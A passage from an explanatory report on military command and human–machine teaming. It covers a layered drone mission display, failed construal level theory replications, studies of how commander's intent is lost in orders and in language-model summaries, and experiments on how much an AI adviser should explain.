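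**Layer 5** has much more intelligence about the research vessel, including signs that it carried radio equipment from an Iranian navy ship to disguise its mission. It also has two facts about the search. To detect mines, the Coronado's own drone must fly at or below 2,000 feet, and it works better at or below 500 feet. The north-west corner of the search area is about 9.5 nautical miles from the coast of Qeshm, an Iranian island.

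**Layer 6** describes the equipment. For example, the RQ-X's sensor estimates depth more accurately from directly above an object, and its weapon makes at most three attempts on each mine.

The rule in layer 4 conflicts with the two facts in layer 5. The search area extends up to half a nautical mile (about 900 metres) inside the 10-mile limit, and the Coronado's own drone could not find mines there without breaking the rule. The layer 5 narration lists the rule, the drone's maximum altitude and the distance to the coast, but not the conflict between them.

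McDermott and Folds favour narration partly because it lets the user stay relatively passive, and they expect a passive user to draw fewer wrong inferences. But a passive listener may also miss a correct inference, especially one that depends on three numbers in the middle of an hour of audio.

### What the upper layers leave out

McDermott and Folds print narration for layers 1 to 3, though only the opening for layer 3. A reader could learn from it what the drone will do, why, when and for which ship, but not that an altitude rule exists. The reader would also have little reason to ask about one, because layer 1 includes an assurance that the drone will stay out of the no-fly zone, which sounds as though someone has dealt with the limits on flying near Iran. That assurance may be true and still mislead an officer who takes the no-fly zone to be the only limit.

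The rule could have appeared earlier, in layer 2, which is defined as covering considerations about the rules of engagement. Placing it in layer 4 was a judgement about its importance, which depends on a distance that appears only in layer 5.

An officer who stops at layer 4, as an approving authority might, knows the rule but doesn't know that the search area crosses the 10-mile limit. An officer who reaches layer 5 learns that the Coronado's own drone would have a problem there. But the RQ-X is making this flight instead, and McDermott and Folds give no search altitude for it in any layer. An officer who read all the narration they print still couldn't tell whether the mission would break the rule, because layers can only help officers find information that someone has entered.

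In decision theory, a summary is sufficient if the full data would not change the best action. Layer 2 is sufficient for a deck crew who need to know when to expect the drone, but not for the officer who approves the search area, who might remove the north-west corner or ask for an exception to the rule if given the full data.

The obvious remedy is to put the conflict in layer 1. The existing narration has 26 words and takes about ten seconds to read aloud, so a warning would have to replace something. "The north-west corner may break the altitude rule" could replace the sentence about the no-fly zone, and is shorter and much more useful. But a person or a program would first have to compare the rule with the map.

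### Who decides what triggers an alert

McDermott and Folds want software to make such comparisons. In another scenario from the same mission, the RQ-X finds what looks like a mine near a zone that politicians have ordered it to avoid. Neither the drone's map nor the operator's is precise enough to show which side of the boundary the mine is on. The operator lets the drone destroy it. Nobody checks the more accurate satellite data, which would have shown that the mine was inside the zone, and the attack causes an international incident.

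With RECITAL, the mine would appear on the operator's map as an alert, prompting the operator to open more detailed information. A similar alert would make the drone return control to the operator for that part of the mission. Using alerts to direct the operator to more detailed layers is better than relying on curiosity, because the operator in the scenario had no reason to doubt the map.

The difficulty is deciding when to raise the alert. McDermott and Folds assign this decision to a "black box", a set of future applications that would scan outside information and pass on whatever was relevant. They don't specify the rule these applications would follow or who would set it.

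Even a simple rule involves a choice about risk. Suppose the drone plots a mine 80 metres outside a straight boundary, and its position errors perpendicular to the boundary follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 metres. The mine has about a 5.5 per cent chance of being inside the zone. The operator would get an alert if the software's threshold were 1 per cent, but not if it were 10 per cent. A low threshold would also produce alerts for many harmless mines, and operators might learn to dismiss the alerts.

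A programmer can calculate the 5.5 per cent but shouldn't decide whether it is acceptable, because that depends on how much harm an incident would do and how urgently ships need the strait. The commander who sets the rules of engagement should also set the threshold, and operators should be able to see it. Otherwise they may assume that no alert means the software has confirmed the mine's position, when it may have calculated a 9 per cent chance of a violation that fell below the threshold.

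The software would also need to account for the imprecision of its map. If it stored the mine's location as an exact point, that point would fall outside the boundary and the software would raise no alert.

McDermott and Folds suggest that machine learning could eventually select the information and learn each user's preferences. That might save time, but preferences are a poor way to predict what information a user will need in a dangerous situation. For example, an officer may have had no reason to open layer 5 until a search area came too close to Iran.

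### Construal level theory

McDermott and Folds justify matching layers to readers with construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed. According to the theory, people think more abstractly about things that seem further away. Something can seem far away because it is distant in time or space, involves people unlike oneself, or is unlikely to happen. For example, someone might think about love and celebration when a wedding is a year away, but about what to wear when it is tomorrow.

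The usual test is a questionnaire called the Behavior Identification Form. For each everyday action, participants choose between a description of how someone does it and a description of why. Locking a door, for example, could be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". Participants who imagine a distant event should choose more of the "why" descriptions.

Early results were impressive but came from small samples. Liberman and Trope's 1998 experiment on time had 32 participants and found an effect of *d* = 0.92, where *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. A 2006 experiment on spatial distance had 68 participants and found *d* = 0.55. In 2020, two years before McDermott and Folds published their design, a notice from the European Association of Social Psychology, *Call for labs for construal level theory replication project*,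 warned that the median study had only 48 participants and that there were signs of publication bias, which arises when successful experiments are published more often than failed ones.

That project became the largest test of the theory. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions to experiments on the four kinds of distance.

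| Distance | Original effect (*d*) | Effect in the replication (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Social | No suitable original | −0.27 |
| Likelihood | No suitable original | 0.03 |

Only the effect of time was in the predicted direction and distinguishable from zero, and it was tiny. Participants who imagined "next year" chose abstract descriptions for an average of 9.41 of the 19 actions, compared with 9.09 for those who imagined "tomorrow".

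The social result was the opposite of what was predicted, probably because the abstract descriptions tend to sound more flattering and participants described people like themselves more generously. When Calderon and colleagues controlled for this, the effect was almost exactly zero.

In *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary in the same journal, supporters of the theory list inattentive participants, poor translations and weak or confusing ways of suggesting distance among the project's faults. They also report a new experiment that found an effect of time. Inattention alone doesn't explain the project's result, since the estimate for time stayed at 0.08 when Calderon and colleagues excluded the fifth of that group who had failed a comprehension check. The complaint about weak manipulations is harder to dismiss. For *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*,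 Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood ran a preregistered study of 485 students, who had to pick out the correct date and spend a minute imagining their lives then. The effect of time was *d* = 0.28. *A case study for optimizing research paradigms* also reports an effect of time, in an experiment that exposed each participant to both near and distant events.

Other evidence is worse for the theory. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference presentation, reports that 19 of 20 published studies failed to replicate. The studies were chosen by a sampling procedure, and the replications had 6,513 participants in all.

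Distance in time probably makes people think slightly more abstractly, at least when they imagine it vividly. The evidence for the other three kinds of distance is weak.

Even the more favourable estimate is too small to help a display designer, because software that chose an officer's layer from the date of the mission would do little better than chance. If one person imagines an event next year and another imagines one tomorrow, an effect of 0.28 means that the first will be the more abstract thinker in about 58 per cent of such pairs. At 0.08 the figure is 52 per cent, and at the original 0.92 it would have been 74 per cent.

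### Layers without the theory

The design would have a further problem even if every replication had succeeded. Construal level theory describes how people tend to think, not what they need to know. A general planning next month's operation from another continent may well think of it in broad terms, but that doesn't mean the general should see only broad terms. The general might benefit most from a concrete reminder that part of the search area is 9.5 miles from Iran.

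The six layers also do not follow the theory closely. In the theory, the most abstract description of an action is its purpose, but layer 1 of the mine-clearing story describes only what the drone will do, where and when. The purpose first appears in layer 2, and McDermott and Folds assign most of the background that explains "why" to layer 4. Successive layers mainly add detail, mixing reasons with technical particulars. A reader who wants to know only why the mission matters must therefore also read a good deal about how it works.

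Layering is justified even without the theory, because readers have limited time and different jobs, however near or far they feel from the mission. Designers of websites and phone apps already use this technique, called progressive disclosure, and McDermott and Folds acknowledge that it is well known.

The proposal also contains a better method for deciding what belongs in each layer. McDermott and Folds first list the tasks that people and machines must perform, then ask what information each task requires and what could go wrong without it. These steps don't use construal level theory. Applying them to the approval of the search area should show that this task requires the altitude rule, the distance to the coast and the RQ-X's search altitude, which would give a designer good reason to show the three together.

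Without the theory, there is much less reason to let software infer the right layer from a reader's rank or distance from the event, and no particular reason to have six layers. McDermott and Folds present the number as a hypothesis and accept that some applications may need fewer.

The paper concludes that pictures combined with narration convey the different levels effectively, but this is a designer's opinion, since there were no participants or measurements. It also proposes a "proximity function" to rate how well an interface connects information to an operator's task and improves situation awareness, but doesn't define the function.

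The proposal's example would make a good trial. Researchers could complete the story by giving the RQ-X a search altitude that breaks the rule, let naval officers open as many layers as they liked, and ask them to approve or change the plan. The important result would be how many officers approved the plan for the north-west corner, and how many of those officers had stopped at layer 3.

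## How orders and intent are understood down the chain of command

An officer using a layered display can open another layer to find a missing fact, but someone who receives an order often has only its words and may be looking at a different scene from the person who wrote it.

On 25 October 1854, at the Battle of Balaclava in the Crimean War, Lord Raglan watched from high ground as Russian troops prepared to remove British guns they had captured on a nearby ridge. He ordered his cavalry to advance rapidly and "try to prevent the enemy carrying away the guns". Lord Lucan, who commanded the cavalry in the valley below, couldn't see those guns. When he asked which ones Raglan meant, the officer who had brought the order waved vaguely towards the end of the valley, where there was a Russian battery. The Light Brigade, about 670 horsemen, charged the battery, and about 110 of them died. An earlier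 order had mentioned the heights where the captured guns stood, but Lucan didn't connect the two orders.

From where Raglan stood, "the guns" could mean only one thing, so he was the person least likely to notice that the phrase was ambiguous.

### Four battalions meet the unexpected

In *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, Shattuck and Woods (2000) measured how often trained officers do what their commander would want when a plan fails. They worked with four active-duty U.S. Army infantry and armour battalions. Each battalion commander received a brigade order and wrote a battalion order with a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then wrote their own orders and briefed them back to the battalion commander.

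An investigator read all the orders and devised two surprises for each battalion. In one, a company was prevented from carrying out its task but could still achieve the battalion commander's larger objective. In the other, the company succeeded unexpectedly and had to decide what to do next. Shattuck and Woods judged that the statements of intent contained enough information to guide the company commanders in both cases.

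The battalion commanders first described the response they expected. The company commanders then thought aloud on video about what they would do, and the battalion commanders watched the recordings and judged whether each response matched their intent. Sixteen company commanders each faced two surprises, for a total of 32 episodes.

| Result | Episodes |
|---|---|
| The battalion commander saw a match, and the researchers agreed | 11 |
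| The battalion commander saw a match, but the response was substantially different | 3 |
| The battalion commander saw a match, but the company commander had misread the situation | 3 |
| The battalion commander saw no match | 15 |

The battalion commanders saw a match in 17 episodes (53 per cent), and the researchers accepted 11 (34 per cent). The company commanders who succeeded began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were, referred to the statement of intent, and recognised that they had to coordinate with their neighbours. Those who failed generally didn't mention the intent. Some waited for more information, and some kept to their assigned task after an event elsewhere had put the whole battalion's goal at risk.

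In *Defining "Soldier Intent" in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*, a review for the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, Holder (2017) notes that the time two commanders had worked together made no significant difference to how well one understood the other's intent. Some pairs also disagreed about the meaning of basic terms such as "delay". In *Should we Rethink How We Do OPORDs*, a later account of the experiment, Hoffman and Shattuck (2006) report that battalion commanders typically reacted with "Why would he do that?" and company commanders with "How'd he expect me to know that?"

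Stewart (2009), in *Mission Command: Problem Bounding or Problem Solving?*, points out that the battalion commanders seem to have compared each response with their own preferred action. The figure of 34 per cent may therefore exclude different actions that still served the intent. The battalion commanders accepted three substantially different responses because the officers were "thinking along the right lines". Counting those three as successes raises the rate to 14 out of 32, or 44 per cent. The rate would be higher still if some of the 15 rejected responses were sound alternatives, though at least one commander started something he had no time to finish.

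Stewart's criticism changes our understanding of what the experiment measured, but the result is still a concern. If a battalion commander expects a company to hold a hill and the company attacks instead, the attack may be sensible, but the artillery and the neighbouring company will have prepared for a defence.

Shattuck and Woods partly blame how the commanders wrote their intent. Army doctrine called for a statement of what to achieve, but many commanders also prescribed a very specific method. When an unforeseen event rules out that method, describing it doesn't help the company commander, who needs to know which other methods would be acceptable.

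### What squad leaders passed on

The company commanders had the battalion order in writing, but leaders at the bottom of the chain of command often pass orders on by word of mouth. Dyer, Bennett and Sulzen (1985), in *Infantry Rifle Squad Operation Orders*, recorded American squad leaders doing this before a mock battle. A platoon leader read out an order of 17 statements, and each squad leader had 15 minutes to prepare for the mission and brief the squad.

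In the main group of 43 recordings, more than half of the squad leaders relayed the same five statements accurately and completely. More than half left out seven other statements, and about a quarter did not pass on the mission statement.

Most of the losses were omissions, but one distortion was common. The platoon leader had said that the enemy "has not used chemical weapons so far". This was relayed correctly by 44 per cent of the squad leaders, while 35 per cent got it wrong, usually by saying that the enemy had no chemical weapons. The error turned a report about the past into a claim about what the enemy had, and gave soldiers less reason to keep their masks ready. The platoon leader also told squads to move in a certain formation unless they were in contact with the enemy, and 37 per cent of squad leaders relayed this incompletely, mostly by leaving out the exception.

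Half the squad leaders briefed only their two team leaders, who then had to repeat the order to everyone else. If each retelling preserved a statement 60 per cent of the time, a soldier two retellings away would hear it 36 per cent of the time.

These losses had little visible effect on the fighting. The content of the squad leader's order was only weakly related to the outcome, and the best predictor was how much the opposing force had practiced. But each squad fought only one short engagement, against three defenders who had no chemical weapons, so a missing warning about chemical attack could not have affected the result.

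### Length and layout

Officers often recommend shorter orders. In *Commander's Intent*, Dotterer blamed poor results on lengthy guidance from company commanders, based on what observers had seen at an Army training centre. The Marine Corps Association's *Simple Orders in Complex Warfare* adds that clear and concise intent matters more when units are dispersed or communications are likely to fail. Neither source is a controlled comparison of long and short orders.

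Holder reports that the psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 statements of intent, which ranged from 21 to 484 words. Stewart notes that in a set of 35 from brigade and battalion exercises, more than a third of the content described the plan, which was already elsewhere in the order. Only eight of the 35 gave the higher-level goals that the mission served. Klein suspected that the exercises were partly responsible, because they didn't simulate any activity by the division or corps above the brigade.

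A long statement may therefore fail because readers can't take it all in, or because the extra words prescribe a method and leave out the reason. Cutting it in half would help with the first problem but not necessarily the second.

The layout of an order also affects how well it is understood. Hoffman and Shattuck examined ten orders from combat, training and experiments, and found the commander's intent scattered through the documents and sometimes missing. They redrew one order as 26 "concept maps", diagrams in which labelled lines join boxes containing ideas. The top map showed the five standard sections of an order, and readers could click through to more detailed maps.

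This was a form of layered presentation, which Hoffman and Shattuck compared with ordinary text. Cadets and experienced officers remembered the order equally well in either form, although none of them had seen such diagrams before. Experienced officers found information in the diagrams more than two minutes faster on average. Hoffman and Shattuck do not say how many people took part. The result suggests that layers help officers find something they have been told to look for, but it does not show that the officers understood the order better or would have opened the right diagram without being asked.

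### Repeating the plan back

Armies try to catch misunderstandings by having subordinates explain their orders. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025) describe two American versions. In a confirmation brief, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent. In a back-brief, they explain in detail how they plan to carry out their part, including routes, timings and risks. Madison and colleagues write that restating the mission and intent shows that subordinates have understood both correctly, but provide no measurements.

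The experiment by Shattuck and Woods gives some reason to doubt back-briefs. All 16 company commanders had briefed their orders back before the surprises came, yet most of their responses did not match their commanders' intent. The experiment had no group without back-briefs, so the responses might have matched even less often without them. But a back-brief on the plan mainly tests whether the subordinate understands the plan. Intent becomes important when the plan has failed, and an officer can describe every step of an attack without knowing what the commander would give up if it stalled.

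A commander also cannot rely on confused subordinates to ask questions, because they may not realize they have misunderstood. Farrell's *Measuring Common Intent during Effects Based Planning* studied a multinational exercise in which headquarters staff judged whether statements about the commander's intent were true or false. They were right about 70 per cent of the time. Staff at sites in non-English-speaking countries did worse than the others but were no less confident.

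Shattuck and Woods suggest checking whether subordinates understand the intent by asking how they would apply it in hypothetical situations. A battalion commander could ask, "What will you do if the bridge is gone when you get there?" The question takes a minute, and the answer would show more about their understanding than a fluent repetition of the order. Training provides some support for the idea. After 166 soldiers in 49 Army teams used a scenario-based tool of this kind for two hours, their interpretations of intent were more alike.

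### Five ways an abstract order fails

These cases involve several different faults, and a display or an order form that prevents one may do nothing about the others.

| Fault | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear referent | "The guns", seen from the valley | A grid reference, a marked map or an agreed definition |
| Missing reason | A task with no higher-level goal | One sentence on what the task makes possible |
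| Limit sent by another channel | An altitude rule kept apart from the search plan | The limit shown beside the task it restricts |
| Unstated priority between goals | "Take the bridge quickly and intact" | A statement of which goal gives way |
| Condition lost in summary | "Not used so far" becomes "has none" | The original wording, one click away |

McDermott and Folds designed RECITAL mainly to address the third fault, since it brings rules, intent and authority together. It would not have shown Lucan which guns to attack.

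The faults also differ in whether the reader can notice them, and a short order is most likely to mislead when it still seems complete. Lucan realized he didn't know which guns Raglan meant, and he asked. A subordinate can usually see that an order gives no reason. But a squad that hears "the enemy has no chemical weapons" can't tell that the sentence originally ended differently, and an officer who has never seen a rule won't ask about it.

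Commanders can easily leave priorities out of an order because goals rarely conflict while the plan is working. Suppose a company is ordered to take a bridge quickly and intact, and finds explosives on it that engineers would need two hours to remove. One commander would rush the bridge and another would wait, and both could justify their choice from the order. Stating in the order that taking the bridge intact matters more than taking it early would settle the question.

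There is experimental evidence for stating priorities. In *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007) had people in a simulated law enforcement task rank possible courses of action, then measured agreement as the correlation between rankings. On the usual scale, identical rankings score 1 and opposite rankings score −1, so a subordinate who swaps the leader's top two choices out of four still scores 0.8. Correlation is a fairer measure than checking only whether the first choices match, which Stewart complained the battalion study did.

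Holder reports as the main result that people shared the leader's interpretation more closely, and adapted better, when the statement of intent gave priorities such as risk and cost than when it prescribed particular actions.

### Writing intent for machines

Better software doesn't necessarily help people understand a commander's intent. In an experiment with American and Singaporean command teams, those with more advanced tools were worse at distinguishing true statements about the intent from false ones than those with basic tools. Conveying intent is harder when the software itself has to interpret the order.

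*Machine Interpretable Representation of Commander's Intent* (Gustavsson, Hieb and colleagues, 2008) proposed a formal structure for a commander's intent. The structure builds on a command language with fixed fields for who gives a task, who carries it out, what the action is, and where, when and why it should happen. It represents intent as a purpose, a set of key actions, an end state and "expressives", which describe the commander's style, including experience, willingness to take risks, use of force and ethics.

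The end state is probably the easiest part of a commander's intent for software to use, because a program can compare "no enemy vehicles south of the river at 18:00" with sensor reports. The purpose helps when the end state becomes impossible, but only if the program can work out which other results would serve that purpose. Giving the purpose its own field also lets anyone see when it has been left blank.

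The expressives are meant to record the unwritten knowledge that an experienced subordinate has of a commander. A chief of staff may know, for example, that the general will accept a delay to avoid street fighting but will not leave a cut-off unit behind. A label such as "moderate willingness to take risks" would not convey that. Two commanders could choose the same label and still disagree about difficult cases, so the software would also need examples or numerical limits.

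Holder concludes that a statement of intent alone is not enough for people and won't be enough for robots either. A robot would also need information from the rest of the order and background knowledge about its surroundings. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) rates several principles of mission command as "Yes and No" for machines, depending on what the machine can do and its role alongside people.

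### What language models drop

Large language models make a fixed format less necessary because they can process orders written in ordinary prose. Staffs can also use them to shorten orders. The most relevant measurements of what the models leave out when they shorten a text come from outside the military.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for conclusions broader than those in the original, such as a claim that a treatment "is effective" when the text said only that it "was effective" in a particular group of patients. Three of the models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models'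 summaries as in summaries by people. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made them overgeneralise more.

As with the chemical weapons error, a statement limited to what someone had observed lost that limit, and the shorter version was still fluent and plausible. The squad leaders show that people make this kind of error too. But the 43 squad leaders made different mistakes, while a staff that sends every report through the same model may get the same error everywhere.

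A second test is relevant to limits that arrive separately from the order. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same tasks, with the instructions either all in one message or in pieces over several messages. Average performance was 39 per cent lower when the instructions came in pieces. The models tended to guess at the missing details, attempt an answer too early and then keep it even when later messages contradicted it. Most of the loss disappeared when the researchers put all the pieces into one message, so the wording of the pieces was not the main cause.

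Military orders often arrive like this, as a main order followed by amendments. These results suggest that software should rebuild the complete, current order after each amendment and give the model that version instead of the message history.

A model can miss instructions when one message contains hundreds of them. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025), Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked 20 models to write business reports that followed up to 500 simple instructions, each to include a particular word. When given 500, the best model followed 68 per cent. Few orders contain that many requirements, but the rules of engagement, airspace restrictions and annexes for a large operation could.

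The models in all three studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are much more capable, so the percentages should not be applied to the software staffs use now. The kinds of error are still worth testing for. A suitable military test would be to mark every exception, time limit and expression of doubt in real orders, then count how many remain in the summary.

### Short orders or explicit ones

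A subordinate who gets a short, intent-based order knows its purpose, and so can use an opportunity that the commander didn't foresee or carry on when the radio fails. A detailed plan may not last long enough to be useful. Shattuck and Woods cite a field study of technicians working with an expert system, an early kind of AI that advised them. The correct solution departed from the prepared procedure in 78 per cent of cases.

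Short orders work because most of the intent is unspoken. Stewart describes how the Canadian researchers Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann compare intent to an iceberg, with the written order as the small visible part and shared training, customs and expectations as the rest. Where people don't share these, commanders tend to write more down. Stewart quotes a general with long experience of multinational forces, who warned that using mission command with people who don't really understand it is likely to bring "chaos". The general said that coalitions therefore tend towards detailed orders.

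The same argument applies to software. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about military customs, but it lacks what staff learn from serving with a particular commander and attending last week's briefing. It may interpret the order reasonably but not as the commander meant it.

The evidence favours giving software orders that are explicit about the purpose, priorities, limits and conditions but leave the method open. A program told only to follow a fixed route has no guidance if the route is blocked, just as a company commander would have none. An order to a search drone could name the area and the reason for the search, give the minimum altitude near the coast, and state that staying above it matters more than covering the whole area. The software could then choose its own path, and the order would be much shorter than a flight plan.

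The order should also describe the outcomes the commander does not want, which Klein called "anti-goals". Stewart reports that Australian officers rated anti-goals the least important of eight parts of an intent statement, and that American commanders used them less often than any other part. Leaving them out may be safe with a captain who already knows not to block the only road to a hospital, but it is less safe with software designed to find the fastest way to close a road.

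No list of anti-goals will be complete, so the software also needs an instruction for cases that the order doesn't cover. The natural choice is to have it ask the operator, but the commander also has to decide in advance whether it should wait, withdraw or continue if communications are down. That decision may be the most important line in the order.

Commanders can check software more thoroughly than they can check people. Asking a language model to repeat the order is a weak test, because the model can paraphrase it fluently and still act on a different interpretation. Shattuck and Woods's method would suit software well. They could put only two surprises to each company commander, but a staff could run the software through thousands the night before a mission and show the commander the cases in which it chose something unexpected. Some of those choices would be software errors, and others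 would reveal a priority the commander had forgotten to write down, while there was still time to add it.

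## Experiments on how much an AI adviser should explain

An operator has to accept or reject each action the software recommends, usually without time to redo the analysis. Showing the reasons for a recommendation should help, but they take time to read, and a persuasive reason can make a bad recommendation more attractive.

To test whether an explanation helps operators judge advice, experimenters can make some of the advice wrong on purpose. An explanation that only makes operators more agreeable will lead them to accept more of the bad advice as well as the good. Researchers call an operator's trust well calibrated if the operator follows the adviser when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong.

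Much of the early military work on this question came from Jessie Chen and colleagues at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida. In some of their experiments, people's decisions improved with each addition to the explanation. In another, those given the most explanation caught far fewer errors than those given slightly less.

### Three levels of explanation

In 2014 Chen and colleagues proposed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT. An agent here is software, with or without a robot body, that observes its surroundings and pursues a goal. The model takes Endsley's three levels of situation awareness (perception, comprehension and projection) and sets out what the agent should show for each. An invented recommendation for defending a military base illustrates the levels.

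| Level | What the operator sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's state, goal and plan | "Send Drone 4 to look at the truck by the north gate." |
| 2 | Its reasons, and the limits it took into account | "It is dark, and Drone 4 has an infrared camera. Drone 2 is closer but has only a daylight camera." |
| 3 | The outcome it predicts | "Drone 4 will arrive in six minutes and can stay for 40." |
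| Uncertainty | How far the prediction could be off | "It may take nine minutes, because the wind report is three hours old." |

An operator who sees only level 1 can accept or reject the AI's recommendation. With level 2, an operator who knows that the gate has floodlights can see that the reason for choosing Drone 4 no longer applies and send Drone 2 instead. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of the group's own work, makes the same argument in general terms. If an agent shows that three constraints shaped its plan, an operator with newer intelligence can tell it to ignore one of them. Without the explanation, the operator might never learn that an unnecessary constraint had made the plan worse.

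Uncertainty was originally part of level 3. Later experiments treated it separately, because a prediction and the doubts about it may affect people differently.

Endsley's levels build on one another, but the levels of the transparency model are meant to be independent. A display could show that Drone 4 will arrive in six minutes without explaining why the agent chose it. But the group's experiments generally added the levels in order, so if participants did best with levels 1 to 3, the result can't show whether level 3 would have been enough without level 2.

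Researchers elsewhere have also used the model. For example, Xu et al. used its three levels in a study of how people cooperate with several agents at once.

### Choosing plans for unmanned vehicles

The strongest evidence for fuller explanation comes from tasks in which people choose between plans. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had college students direct a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles. A simulated agent suggested which vehicles to send and which routes to use, and the student decided which plan to carry out. The explanations appeared as text, as features of the vehicles on the map and as a pie chart.

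The experiment compared level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, and all three levels with uncertainty included. With the fullest display, students made the best decisions and were best at following correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. They also trusted the agent more, and they took no longer to respond and reported no higher workload.

The fullest display added predictions and uncertainty together, so either could have produced the final improvement. Stowers and colleagues separated them in a follow-up for IMPACT, a Pentagon-funded programme on managing several unmanned vehicles at once. They moved most of the explanation below the map, as text and a sliding scale. Every display showed the plan and the reasons for it. One added predictions, and another added both predictions and uncertainty.

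Students again performed best with the fullest display, so information about uncertainty seems to have helped. Their workload did not increase, but this time they took significantly longer to respond, probably because they had more to read. They also trusted the agent's ability to analyse information more. *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, a journal article on a similar base-defence task, describes a display that added reasons and uncertainties to the basic map without a separate level for predictions. It too reports gains in performance and calibration.

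The longer response time would hardly matter to an air planner on a 72-hour cycle, but it could matter to a console crew with less than seven minutes to identify an aircraft, especially if several recommendations arrived in that time.

It is less certain that students did better because they understood the agent. A predicted arrival time helps people choose between plans, whoever calculated it. Students given the same predictions in a plain table, with no agent and no recommendation, might have chosen just as well, but none of these comparisons included such a display.

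### Monitoring a robot

Some operators have no recommendation to judge and need only to know what a machine is doing. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, studied this with a simulated ground robot that travels with a squad of soldiers. They divided 45 college students into three groups of 15, each with a different display:

- The status group saw four icons for the robot's perception, battery, mechanical condition and communications, coloured green, yellow or red.
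- The zones group also saw areas on the map where shelling, jamming or rough ground might hinder the robot, and areas that would help it.
- The forecast group saw all of this, along with the predicted state of the robot's resources and an indication of which zones were uncertain.

The students answered questions while watching the robot follow six routes. The three groups averaged 78, 78 and 76 per cent on the four questions used to compare them. A combined statistical test showed some difference between the groups, but no two groups differed reliably on any single question.

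The gap was much larger when students had to say why the robot's resources had fallen. The status group scored 31 per cent, the zones group 86 and the forecast group 79. But the status group had no zones on its screen and couldn't have known the answer, so Boyce and colleagues left this question out of the main comparison. The forecasts brought no improvement between the two groups that could have known it.

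Students rated their trust before and after the task. Trust rose from 57.2 to 60.7 in the zones group and fell slightly in the other two. Workload was about the same in all three groups. The experiment didn't measure response times, and it couldn't measure rates of correct acceptance or rejection because the students made no decisions.

When asked afterwards which parts of the display they had used or found useful, 12 of the 15 students in the forecast group named the current status icons and three named the zones. Nobody named the predictions or the uncertainty markings, the only features that made their display different. In the zones group, 11 students had named the zones. The predictions and markings seem to have drawn the forecast group's attention away from the zones, which other students relied on. Boyce and colleagues suggested making the predictions look less like the current status.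 They considered the experiment closer to a pilot because the groups were so small.

A later study of the same robot gave a better result for predictions. Selkowitz and colleagues (2017) had each participant use four versions of the display while also watching for threats. Participants understood the robot's reasons and predicted its next action better with all three levels than with the first two alone. Adding uncertainty brought no further improvement. Trust was highest with all three levels, and workload did not differ.

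This design was stronger in one respect, because each participant served as their own comparison. But both studies tested what participants knew about the robot, not what they decided to do with it. An operator may correctly report that the battery is running down and still send the robot too far.

### RoboLeader and the convoy

The clearest evidence that adding detail can do harm comes from two experiments with an agent called RoboLeader. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports results for 60 people in each experiment, mostly of student age, with 20 at each of three levels of explanation.

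Participants supervised a simulated convoy of one crewed vehicle, one ground robot and one drone. Map icons marked possible hazards on the planned route, such as fog, traffic or a roadside bomb. Messages from command reported whether a hazard was real or had cleared. Participants also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer questions from command. A message arrived about every 30 seconds.

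On each of three half-hour missions, RoboLeader suggested six detours, four right and two wrong. Participants had enough information to tell which were which. One group received only a notice recommending a change of route. The reason group also received the cause, such as a potential roadside bomb. The reason-and-age group received the cause and how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the information, which made its messages only a few characters longer than the reason group's.

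In the first experiment, the map showed hazards on the planned route but nothing about the detour.

| Hazards shown on the planned route only | No reason | Reason | Reason and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice rejected | 46% | 81% | 56% |
| Good advice accepted | 93% | 91% | 94% |
| Average decision time | 7.6 seconds | 7.5 seconds | 8.1 seconds |
| Trust, on a scale from 12 to 84 | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

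People given no reason accepted an average of 3.25 of the six bad recommendations, compared with 1.14 in the reason group and 2.65 in the reason-and-age group. Chance wouldn't easily explain the reason group's difference from either of the other groups. The small differences in accepting good advice and in decision time could easily be due to chance, and overall workload didn't differ reliably either.

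The group given the most explanation did worse than the middle group only at catching errors. Across all 18 decisions, it averaged 14.7 correct and the middle group averaged 15.7, a difference that could be due to chance. Two-thirds of the advice was good, and all three groups accepted nearly all of the good advice.

Individual results also differed in ways the averages don't show. Nine people in the reason group accepted no bad advice, compared with six in the reason-and-age group and two in the group without reasons. Nobody in the reason group accepted all six bad recommendations, but two people in the reason-and-age group did. Yet six of the 12 people who got all 18 decisions right were also in that group. Seeing the report's age apparently did some people no harm, and may have helped them, while others did badly with it.

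### Why the age of a report did harm

The reason helped because a bad recommendation was typically based on a hazard that command had already dismissed. Once participants saw the hazard in RoboLeader's explanation, they knew which message to look for or remember.

Wright and colleagues had added the age of the information to encourage people to judge its quality. They concluded that it made the advice ambiguous and that people responded by deferring to the agent. This is plausible because the age came without guidance on how to use it. Fog reported an hour ago may or may not have lifted, and engineers may or may not have cleared a bomb reported six hours ago.

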